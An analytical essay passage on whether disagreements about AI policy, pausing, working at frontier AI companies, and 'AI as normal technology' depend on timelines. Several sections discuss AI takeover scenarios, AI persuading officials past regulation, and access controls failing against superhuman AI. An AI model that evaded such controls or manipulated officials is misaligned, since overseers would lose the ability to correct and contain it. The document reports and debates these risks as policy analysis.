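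Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so whether safe AI is possible is a crux for him. A change in his timeline would not have the same effect unless it also changed his mind about safety.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts his optimism instead of arguing for it. In Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei has to believe that companies can reduce the risk to an acceptable level by running their operations very well and being moderately careful. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from the social and economic ones, but he doesn't expect that to remain true of superintelligence. Prosaic researchers and Soares have much the same disagreement over whether methods that work on weak AI will work on far stronger AI.

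Häggström compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the edge of the Grand Canyon, travelling at 90 km/h. In September he thought Amodei was offering to slow down to 50. After reading about the 14 days he changed this to 85, but he wants the driver to stop either way. The comparison assumes that slowing down doesn't help the driver see. Amodei thinks it does, because researchers would spend the extra time studying models that can teach them a lot.

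### Is the American lead long enough?

Whether one country can slow down alone depends on how much extra time alignment needs. If China is one year behind, the US could slow down on its own for six months and keep its lead, but not for three years.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, estimated that if the US alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If that is still about right, even Amodei's year or two would be longer than the US lead, and would require either a larger lead or a slowdown in China too.

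Amodei's answer to this is to hold China back. According to Mowshowitz, who agrees with him here, Amodei thinks the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he supports three bills in Congress for this purpose. Lifland objects that Amodei barely mentions international coordination in the November essay and seems to think a domestic slowdown would be enough. That may be a little unfair, since approaching China was the third step of the September plan.

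The lead could also disappear suddenly through theft. Lifland and colleagues expect that if an American company trains a SAR soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model. If the company then slowed down for a year to work on safety, a rival could have the same AI without the safety work.

### Would China agree to a deal and keep it?

Amodei wants global coordination "to the extent this is possible", while Lifland thinks a deal is worth a serious attempt. Scher and colleagues accepted in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign their treaty, but expected that to change if leaders understood the danger. Since then the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed this, though a hotline would fall far short of an agreement to halt AI development.

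Two people can agree about China and still disagree about whether to try a pause. Suppose Fay and Gus both expect a SAR in 2027, and both think a pause has a 20% chance of leading to a deal that holds. If no such deal follows, the US will have used up part of its lead for nothing. The table shows their estimates of the chance that AI turns out well.

| | Fay | Gus |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down without pausing | 85% | 20% |
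| Pause, and a deal holds | 95% | 70% |
| Pause, but no deal holds | 75% | 15% |
| Pause, with a 20% chance of a deal | 79% | 26% |

Fay should slow down and Gus should pause. Fay would need at least a 50% chance of a deal to choose a pause too, whereas 9% is enough for Gus. He has little to lose from a failed pause, because he already expects things to go badly. Gus can therefore seem optimistic about diplomacy when he is really pessimistic about alignment, and arguing about how trustworthy China is might not settle their disagreement.

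People with short timelines also disagree about when AI companies should use their lead. Scott Alexander wants people to work hard for a global pause, hopefully one that lasts decades. In *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), he adds that if they don't get one, the companies that take alignment seriously should stay ahead, stop together at the last safe moment and "burn the lead" on alignment research. Studying AI on the brink of superintelligence would be dangerous but should teach them the most. On this view, a pause now that fails to produce a deal would waste months that might have been worth more later.

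The title refers to a rival position, held by Häggström, that a company should stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He says Amodei won't adopt the 60-to-90-day wait without guarantees that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. He thinks this refusal breaks an obvious moral rule that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, unconditionally. Alexander thinks a company that stops should have some plan for what happens if everyone else carries on. The two could agree exactly about how the other companies would behave and still disagree about what Anthropic should do.

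### Can anyone tell whether a particular model is safe?

Amodei wants the government to be able to block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. As models reached certain levels of capability, a company could continue only if its safety and security had improved to match. Companies would make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

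Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research, which works even if nobody can tell which models are dangerous. He thinks the science of risk assessment is currently so poor that regulators have to make contested judgement calls about individual models. He still wants the government to have the power to block models, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

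Someone who thinks evaluators can reliably recognise a dangerous model should prefer Amodei's approach, because a cap also slows down harmless research, but someone who expects dangerous models to pass the tests should prefer the cap. The evidence that a new AI is safe to release may be the kind that people judge badly, as Bowkis and colleagues warned about automated alignment research. This worry applies equally to models trained in 2027 and in 2040.

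### Plan A and Plan S

People who want an international slowdown disagree about what it should involve. Lifland gives two examples of deals he would accept, which his group calls Plan A and Plan S.

Plan A is the AI Futures Project's own plan, set out in its scenario *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the scenario, the US and China agree in 2029 not to race, and each side is able to destroy the other's AI hardware if the deal breaks down. Companies make all AI research public, dozens of them around the world catch up with the frontier, and they move slowly towards superintelligence together. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, and Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues say it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

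Plan S, the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI, would stop progress towards superintelligence completely, potentially for decades. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The limit is low, at about a quarter of the calculations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

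| | Plan A | Plan S |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AI | Many companies develop it slowly | Nobody develops it until it is safe |
| Research on capabilities | All of it is public | The law forbids much of it |
| Superintelligence | 2040 in the scenario | No date, potentially decades away |

Plan A keeps research open so that each country can see what the others are doing. Scher and colleagues would restrict research, which they dislike, because they think a limit on computing power would soon fail otherwise. They cite an estimate that the calculations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations today would need fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could train it without any monitoring. A single breakthrough could make this happen sooner. The transformer, the design behind today's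 language models, reduced the calculations needed by about as much as two years of typical progress.

They are also less confident that AI can help with safety research. One reason to keep developing AI slowly is that stronger models, under close control, could do much of this research. Scher and colleagues reply that early human-level AI might be unable to solve the hard problems quickly, and might not be trustworthy enough for people to use its answers. They think a five-year halt could reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

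Supporters of Plan A worry more about a treaty collapsing. In an online discussion of the two plans, one said that his group had run several war games of a long halt, and that the halt often broke down. A country might leave the treaty after 15 years, when it has a different government and the world has more AI hardware and more countries able to use it. Another supporter feared that a secret project would matter more under Plan S, because a hidden data centre could give a country a decisive advantage if nobody else had advanced AI, but little advantage if everyone else did.

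A defender of the halt replied that Plan S could also end in slow, careful development once people knew how to do it safely. On that view, the two plans are nearly the same until governments have the race under control, and people can work for both in the meantime.

The date of superintelligence affects how long governments have to negotiate, but it doesn't settle any of this. If Lifland expected a SAR in 2037, he could seek the same treaty without asking companies to stop first. His group was already recommending an international deal in July, when Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, still gave only about a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Scher and colleagues want an early agreement because each year there are more chips around the world and people can do more with each one, so inspectors would have more to find if an agreement came later. That reason would hold even if superintelligence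 were far off.

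## Does the dispute over working with AI companies depend on timelines?

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop the companies that build frontier AI, but many people who share their fears work for those companies. Someone can approve of some ways of working with a company and object to others.

The most direct way to work with an AI company is to do safety research as an employee, for example by testing whether a model deceives people. Other employees help shape a company's policies, including when to hold back a model. Funders can also give money. In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Open Philanthropy's head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. People can also stay independent and evaluate models with a company's cooperation, as METR does.

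Joe Rogero, who works at MIRI, argues in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* (2025) that nobody should take a job at a frontier AI company, but he suggests METR, an outside evaluator, as an alternative. The careers advisers at 80,000 Hours are less strict. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, Koehler (2024) describes their overall view as "it's complicated", because the answer depends on the role, the work and the company. They became more worried about such jobs between 2023 and 2024 because of events in the industry.

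### How do dates affect the choice?

Short timelines make today's companies more important. Campos expected that if AGI came before 2030, an existing organisation would build it, and he counted fewer than 15 serious candidates. He thought persuading any researcher at one of them to take the risks seriously would be a "huge win", because that person would probably do more work on alignment and less on capabilities, and their company's AGI would be more likely to be safe. He thought more than 50 companies might be racing by 2030, so influence over any one of them would be worth less.

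Ideas also take time to reach a company from outside. Bilal Chughtai lists the arguments on both sides in *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), which he wrote just before joining a frontier company's safety team. He points out that outside research makes future AI safer only if someone working on that AI reads it, finds it convincing and uses it. An employee, by contrast, has a manager whose job is to make the case for their work. New institutions face a similar delay, since an evaluation group founded in 2027 may have few staff and little reputation by 2028.

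If advanced AI comes later, different companies may matter. Someone who spends five years earning the trust of OpenAI's managers may find that OpenAI no longer leads. In his essay for Forethought, Ord notes that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote it. Partly for this reason, he advises people preparing for later dates to compromise less with those now in control.

Longer timelines could still be a reason to join an AI company, but not one of today's leading companies. Elmore now opposes working for AI companies, but she has said that in 2016 she favoured trying to put safety people into OpenAI. The companies were small then, and safety people had a better chance of setting their standards and culture. If a company founded in 2032 builds the decisive AI in 2040, its first twenty employees could have a lot of influence.

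Very short timelines are a better reason to stay at an AI company than to join one. Rogero expects companies to reserve their most sensitive information for senior researchers, and a graduate who joins in 2027 is unlikely to be senior by 2028.

Short timelines also weaken the case for owning part of a company in order to give the profits away. Some Anthropic employees have pledged much of their equity to charity, but they have to sell it before anyone can spend the money. In September, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Those donations could pay for a great deal of safety work by 2040 but much less by 2028.

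### Does a careful company make its rivals more careful?

Amodei's main argument for running an AI company doesn't depend much on timelines. He thinks a company that builds AI carefully can start a "race to the top", in which its rivals copy its safety practices. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

In his November essay, Amodei explains how the race is supposed to work. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques so that other companies can use them. It also competes for staff, and many recruits choose it because of some responsible practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few do, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have the same effect.

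Amodei admits that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports this strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission.

Critics think that working with AI companies speeds up AI development, and that this harm outweighs any benefit. Some argue that by starting a "safety-first" company that competed on capabilities, Anthropic's founders shortened timelines so much that no good they did later could make up for it. They also think a company with a reputation for caution makes the whole race look more respectable. These critics believe timelines are short partly because of lab engagement, so they don't accept short timelines as a reason for more of it.

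The two sides could agree on when dangerous AI will arrive and how much the company accelerates it, and still disagree about whether the company does good. Suppose the company's example lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, but the extra competition brings dangerous AI six months closer. Someone who thinks an extra year would lower the risk by 1 point should be glad the company exists, because losing six months adds back only half a point, but someone who thinks a year would lower it by 5 points should wish the company didn't exist, because the same loss adds back 2.5.

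### Do safety practices spread between companies?

Some safety practices have spread among AI companies. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did the same the following May. But Anthropic's example was only one source of pressure on them. The British government had asked companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and METR was promoting the idea too.

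Safety standards remained low overall. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades the companies on safety. In its winter 2025 grades, no company scored above C+ overall or above D for preparing for existential risks, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Lab Safety Culture*. The wiki adds that xAI released its Grok 4 model without any safety documentation. The grades suggest that any race to the top hadn't got very far, though they don't show whether the companies would have done even worse without Anthropic.

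In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a promise that had bound it regardless of what its rivals did, according to TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. In the revised policy, quoted by PJ Media (2026), Anthropic says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". This allows it to continue development if its rivals catch up.

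Embedded evaluators are a more encouraging case for Amodei. Anthropic has begun working with them, OpenAI has said it will admit them, and a White House accord on superintelligence recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

Perhaps companies copy each other's practices when these are easy to adopt, such as publishing a framework or admitting a few evaluators, but not when they would make a company fall behind. A few cases can't establish this, but it fits the view of Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, that companies can get large safety benefits from measures easy enough for others to adopt. If he is right, a careful company might do much of its good from second or third place, while accelerating the field less than it would by leading. Amodei agrees that the race to the top can work from behind, though less powerfully.

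### Why did one researcher quit while others stayed?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Nolan reported that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were "locked in a race to get there first".

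Coxon's timeline was short. He told the Wall Street Journal that events could slip beyond effective human control by the end of 2027, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*.

Some of his colleagues publicly agreed with him but stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that AI could cause human extinction in the next few years. He said researchers can nudge AIs towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his research will make extinction less likely.

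Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, had joined Anthropic ten months earlier to help design Claude's character. He had similar fears. He wrote when he announced the move that the technology had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's entire future, and that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He thought nobody in a wiser world would allow Anthropic or its rivals to try.

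| | View of the danger | Work at Anthropic | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | People could lose control by the end of 2027 | Pretraining | Left |
| Marks | Extinction possible within a few years | Safety research | Stayed |
| Hubinger | More than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years | Alignment research | Stayed |
| Carlsmith | At least a 10% chance that AI destroys humanity's future, with no date given | Claude's character | Joined |

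None of the four gave a full probability distribution, so their timelines might differ by several years. But Coxon and Marks both think disaster could come very soon, and one left while the other stayed.

Their jobs may explain part of this. Pretraining makes models more capable, whereas Marks is trying to make them safer, so each might approve of the other's choice. Coxon also didn't tell every researcher to resign. He asked them whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", which they can do without leaving their jobs. Marks had already signed a July letter in which employees of several AI companies called for tools to slow AI development.

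Coxon and Carlsmith do seem to disagree about the argument that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. Carlsmith thinks this argument is the only viable justification for trying to build it, since he doesn't believe the benefits alone are worth the risk. Coxon presents "it's happening anyway" as an excuse for keeping quiet. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pressing ahead.

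They may also expect different things of Anthropic. Coxon told Axios he hadn't seen it compromise on safety to outlast its competitors, but he believes a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team there and resigned in February, said his team was already constantly facing "pressures to set aside what matters most", according to Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026).

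Carlsmith shares some of these worries. He is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling cost to its business. He thinks a time may come when it should drop out of the race on its own, and wishes he were more confident that it would. But he believes the world is better off with Anthropic than without it, because a frontier company is unusually well placed to study alarming behaviour in its models, share the evidence and support regulation. He would also consider working for a company that was harmful on balance if his own work there did more good than harm.

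### How much can one employee change?

Rogero thinks that no individual who joins now can slow AI development from inside a company. They would have to gain influence at a company committed to going faster, avoid adopting its outlook, push it to act against its financial interests and survive the backlash. He thinks this approach has already been tried at OpenAI and failed. In spring 2024, many of its safety-focused employees, some very senior, left because they had lost confidence that its leaders would prioritize safety enough.

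Employees have more power as a group. Chughtai points out that Sam Altman is still OpenAI's chief executive because its staff supported him when the board dismissed him in 2023. By Nolan's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed the July letter. Two months later, Amodei called for slower progress, linking to the letter and using its phrase "pacing the frontier". He gave other reasons, so the letter may not have persuaded him. But a chief executive who relies on a few thousand sought-after researchers has good reason to listen when many of them sign something.

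Leaving can also have an effect. Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for a similar one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, and about 1 million for Sharma's. Yet Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and a journalist quoted by Fortune (2026) observed that he revealed no secret information about either company. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the response largely to timing, because the public had turned against data centres earlier in the year. If so, another researcher who resigns may not get the same attention.

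Amodei's account of the race to the top also implies that resignations matter. If companies change their practices when recruits explain why they chose a rival, they should also take notice when researchers explain why they quit.

### Who would do the job otherwise?

An employee's effect also depends on who the company would have hired instead. Chughtai says that far more people want to join frontier safety teams than the teams can hire, and that the next-best candidate may or may not be much worse.

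In a made-up example, Hana could do 10 units of good a year on a company's safety team. If she turns the job down, the company will need six months to hire the runner-up, who would do 8 units a year. Hana would instead do 4 units a year at a small non-profit that can't find anyone else. If Hana takes the job, the runner-up leaves the field. The table shows the total good the two would do before AI arrives.

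| | AI arrives in 1 year | AI arrives in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hana joins the company | 10 | 100 |
| Hana joins the non-profit | 8 | 116 |

Hana should join the company if AI is a year away and the non-profit if it is ten years away, because a six-month gap matters much more when time is short. But if the company can replace her quickly, say within a month, the non-profit is the better choice in both cases.

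The same comparison applies to harm. Someone whose work speeds up AI makes a difference only if the person hired instead would have sped it up less. Some people therefore argue that they may as well take the job, since they care more about safety than the typical engineer and won't advance capabilities any faster. Rogero replies that he wouldn't want humanity's future to depend on his "not being too good" at his job.

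People also disagree about how much safety research speeds up AI. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is a way of getting AI to do what people want, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Rogero thinks companies will use any safety research that can improve their products, and that most of it helps them keep scaling up without solving the hard problems. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community used to be too careful about this. Someone who agrees with Rogero would expect Marks's research to make things worse, whether superintelligence arrives in 2028 or 2045.

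### Can insiders keep their own judgement?

Chughtai warned that working at a company would probably change his views, perhaps without his noticing. People tend to drift towards the opinions of those they talk to every day, though he added that this could bring them closer to the truth if their colleagues are right. Employees who own shares also face financial pressure, because they lose out if the company slows down. Until May 2024, OpenAI used departing employees' equity to get them to sign agreements not to criticise it.

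Coxon left Anthropic two months before he would have received any shares, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation. He still owns shares in OpenAI. Carlsmith decided to accept shares for the time being. He acknowledged the conflict of interest, but he also valued being able to donate and his own security and freedom. To limit the pressure on his judgement, he planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. He also agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, so he could publish freely on other subjects.

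One Anthropic employee thought his shares influenced his judgement very little compared with his friends, his status and his wish to stay in the know. Another person replied that a bias can affect people even if they don't notice it. If social pressure is the stronger influence, refusing shares won't do much to protect anyone's judgement. Social pressure also affects people who oppose the companies, since someone who works at a campaign group spends their days with colleagues who oppose them too.

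These pressures probably build up over time, so they matter more for someone planning a fifteen-year career at a company than for someone who expects the decisive period to end within two years. But someone with the shorter timeline also has less time to notice a mistake and leave.

### Is it wrong to take part at all?

Some people object to working for an AI company even if it would do some good. Chughtai thought it reasonable to feel bad about joining an organisation building something so dangerous, even in a role that promotes safety. On this view, taking part in a project that might kill everyone is wrong in itself, as working for an arms dealer might be even if a worse person would otherwise take the job.

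Carlsmith takes the objection seriously because he believes no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive. But he thinks joining can still be permissible, partly because some safety researchers he knows at AI companies, including Hubinger, seem to him to be doing the right thing.

A related argument is that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing but all of them would do better if they all stopped. On this view, each company should stop, because that is what it wants every company to do. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will keep racing whatever anyone else does. Anthropic's decision to stop wouldn't be part of a shared decision with them, so they would keep racing even if Anthropic stopped.

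His reply depends on how many such developers there are, and it wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks taking part is wrong whatever others do. That person would turn down the same job in 2026 and 2056, as long as the company was still building something that might kill everyone.

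## Is the dispute over AI as a normal technology about dates?

Coxon left Anthropic and Carlsmith joined it, but both fear that AI could be catastrophic. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor see the technology differently. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they describe AI as a tool, expect its effects to spread over decades, and argue that people can keep control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

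*AI 2027* came out less than two weeks before *AI as Normal Technology*, and people have treated the two as opposites ever since, with one side saying AI will be fast and the other that it will be slow. Of the four main disputes, this one looks the most likely to be about dates.

### Why would the effects be slow?

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to its social effects into stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*.

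| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a new method, such as large language models | They crowd around popular ideas and neglect others |
| Innovation | Companies build products, such as code editors that use AI | A model may be capable of a task but not reliable at it |
| Early adoption | People start using the products | They need time to learn, and caution where mistakes are costly |
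| Adaptation | Organisations, laws and norms change | Businesses have to reorganise and governments have to rewrite rules |

AI can pass the bar exam, but answering exam questions isn't a lawyer's job. One tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate when its makers tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

Slow adoption also holds back invention. Narayanan thinks AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and now has to learn by doing. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because companies could safely make the driving conditions only slightly harder at each step.

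In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI's effects to be slow "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly". Suppose a new drug takes 4 years to discover and 8 years to test on patients. AI that made discovery instant would cut the wait from 12 years to 8, but even more capable AI wouldn't cut it further unless somebody also changed the trials.

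### Resilience instead of restriction

"AI as Normal Technology" recommends a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever the source. It contrasts this with nonproliferation, or trying to stop dangerous AI from spreading, for instance by restricting which models companies can release.

Their fullest defence of this is *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). Nuclear nonproliferation has partly worked because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, they say, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A restriction might therefore delay the spread of a capability by a few months, and if nobody had prepared by the time it failed, the shock would be worse. They would rather pay people to find security flaws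 in hospitals and power grids, or screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully.

"AI as Normal Technology" doesn't reject every restriction. It treats American export controls on chips as a modest measure, and says that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. But it warns that a serious attempt at nonproliferation could lead to government licences for models and limits on what researchers can publish.

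This part of their case doesn't depend on slow adoption, since criminals can use AI without the years of reorganisation a company may need. They say the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders. They point out that automated tools have been better than people at finding some software flaws for years, and are free for anyone to use. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. That is a reasonable precedent, but hospitals, for example, have to find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them, and many lack the staff.

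### How AI 2027 gets around the bottlenecks

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, an AI company automates its programming early in 2027, then the rest of its research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending, the company races on with AI it has reason to distrust, and humanity loses control and dies. In the other, the company slows down to build safer AI, and people survive.

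The essay *Lab vs. Life* compares two views of AI progress. In one, most of the decisive progress happens inside a single company. In Narayanan and Kapoor's account, researchers need constant feedback from people using AI in the real world.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious. The project's scenario requires only AI companies, governments and armed forces to adopt AI quickly. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own models, so few of the barriers that slow down a hospital apply to them. A company that had superintelligence could then use it to remove other people's barriers, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape.

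They also doubt that AI must learn slowly from the real world. A teenager can learn to drive in a few months, so learning to drive doesn't inherently take two decades. Future AI might need far less experience than current AI does.

Each side can cite evidence from events so far. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on the scenario's numerical measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later raised to 75%. But after METR's report in November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research as much as the scenario had predicted it would five months later. These measures cover AI's capabilities and its use in research, so they don't show how fast it will change the rest of the economy.

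### What do the two sides agree on?

In July 2025, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, they published 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Much of the list concerns "strong AGI", defined as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if people developed and deployed it within a decade. Kokotajlo's median date for it was then 2030, Thomas Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor gave no date, but expected people to remain better than the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years.

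The table shows how some of the agreements stop short of the main disagreement.

| Subject | What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI | AI will soon match experts on most existing tests | How much the scores reveal about real work |
| Everyday tasks | AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029 | Whether a fix will take 5 to 10 years or much longer |
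| Importance | AI will matter at least as much as the internet | Whether something far more important will quickly follow |
| Automated AI research | A secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous | Whether such a burst will happen, or stall for lack of real-world data |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and it shouldn't be the only defence | Whether other defences would work against strong AGI |

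They also agree that AI shouldn't have autonomous control of critical systems, that governments need more technical expertise, and that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They want AI companies to disclose more about safety and to give independent auditors access.

The two sides no longer agree on one of the forecasts they shared. In November 2025, both said strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A year later, Lifland and colleagues gave AI of roughly that kind a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

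### What if both sides expected the same AI in the same year?

The workshop was a partial test of whether agreeing on forecasts would end the dispute. Participants couldn't find a strong disagreement about the next few years, but they still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

For longer forecasts, the result depends on which event the two sides agree about. If both expected strong AGI to be in wide use by 2035, most of the dispute would end, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed. But they think AGI depends on an AI's environment as well as its design, and that building it would require long experience in the real world. Agreeing on that date therefore means agreeing that people will have overcome these bottlenecks, which settles much more than timing, as would agreeing on a date for an AI takeover.

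The test works better with an event that could happen inside a company. Suppose both sides expect an AI company to automate all of its research in 2028. In a passage of their original essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument for slow effects would still apply "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up". So the two sides would still disagree about at least three things.

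Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree with the AI Futures Project about how capability becomes power. Narayanan and Kapoor think human ability comes largely from our tools, which include AI, so better AI makes people more capable too. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replies that a large enough gap in intelligence outweighs everything else. Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though nobody can say exactly whether he was cleverer than Einstein. Persuasion seems especially important, because regulations would do little to stop an AI that could talk officials into almost anything.

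Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree with the AI Futures Project about how fast institutions adapt. The two sides already disagree about how fast people are adopting AI. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The questions were different, and each side chose the one that fits its idea of adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan considers the share of hours more informative. The AI Futures Project replies that people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, but it still changed how they shop.

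Kokotajlo's record suggests that knowing when AI will have certain abilities isn't enough to predict its effects. In 2021 he published a forecast of AI up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but say his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded.

The two sides would also disagree about whether ordinary methods can keep AI under control. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control an AI without aligning it, for example by limiting what it has access to, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". *AI 2027* agrees that such controls can work on weak AI, but expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. If *AI 2027* is right, a control that worked for years could fail without much warning, whether in 2028 or in 2050.

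So even if both sides agreed on when research will be automated, most of their dispute would remain. They do expect AI to transform the world at very different times. Similarly, the sceptics who expected powerful AI by 2100 thought it wouldn't displace humans until 2450. But those later dates follow from views about power, institutions and control, so the dates don't explain the views.

### Would a different date change either side's policy?

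The AI Futures Project has already changed its recommendations because its forecast moved earlier. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported in August that their timelines had barely moved. The group already wanted an international deal and slower development in the US. In November, after its forecast moved, it called on companies to pause without waiting for governments to reach a deal.

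A much later date might change the policy of *AI 2027* more. *AI 2027* accepts that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI is close, so someone who shared its views but expected strong AGI in 2070 could agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about most policies for the next 30 years. They would still want alignment research, which was already on the joint list.

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less sensitive to news about capabilities. Interest in their essay surged after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, which disappointed many people. They told their new supporters that disappointment with one model was a bad reason to agree with them, because their case had never depended on progress in AI stalling. By the same reasoning, they said, a breakthrough the next day shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

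In a footnote to their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say it is "more likely that we're wrong" if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They also think that if they are wrong, they are probably wrong about nearly everything, because their beliefs depend heavily on each other. They haven't said what policy they would want in that case. Resilience would presumably still help against criminals who use AI, but it might not help much against a superintelligence.

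### What changed in November 2026?

On 10 November, the day Lifland and colleagues published their forecast for 2027, Narayanan and Kapoor announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) say they expect AI capabilities to "continue improving quickly" and highly capable models to remain widely available. They place themselves between people who think superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who want to protect existing institutions from change. Their first group includes many heads of AI companies and also some of the companies' strongest critics, who focus on slowing AI down because they too expect capabilities to determine everything.

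Narayanan and Kapoor also take automated AI research more seriously than before. In 2025, they barely mentioned recursive self-improvement in their essay, and they said in their guide that AI researchers were "nowhere close" to it. Measuring progress towards it is now the first item on the new organisation's agenda.

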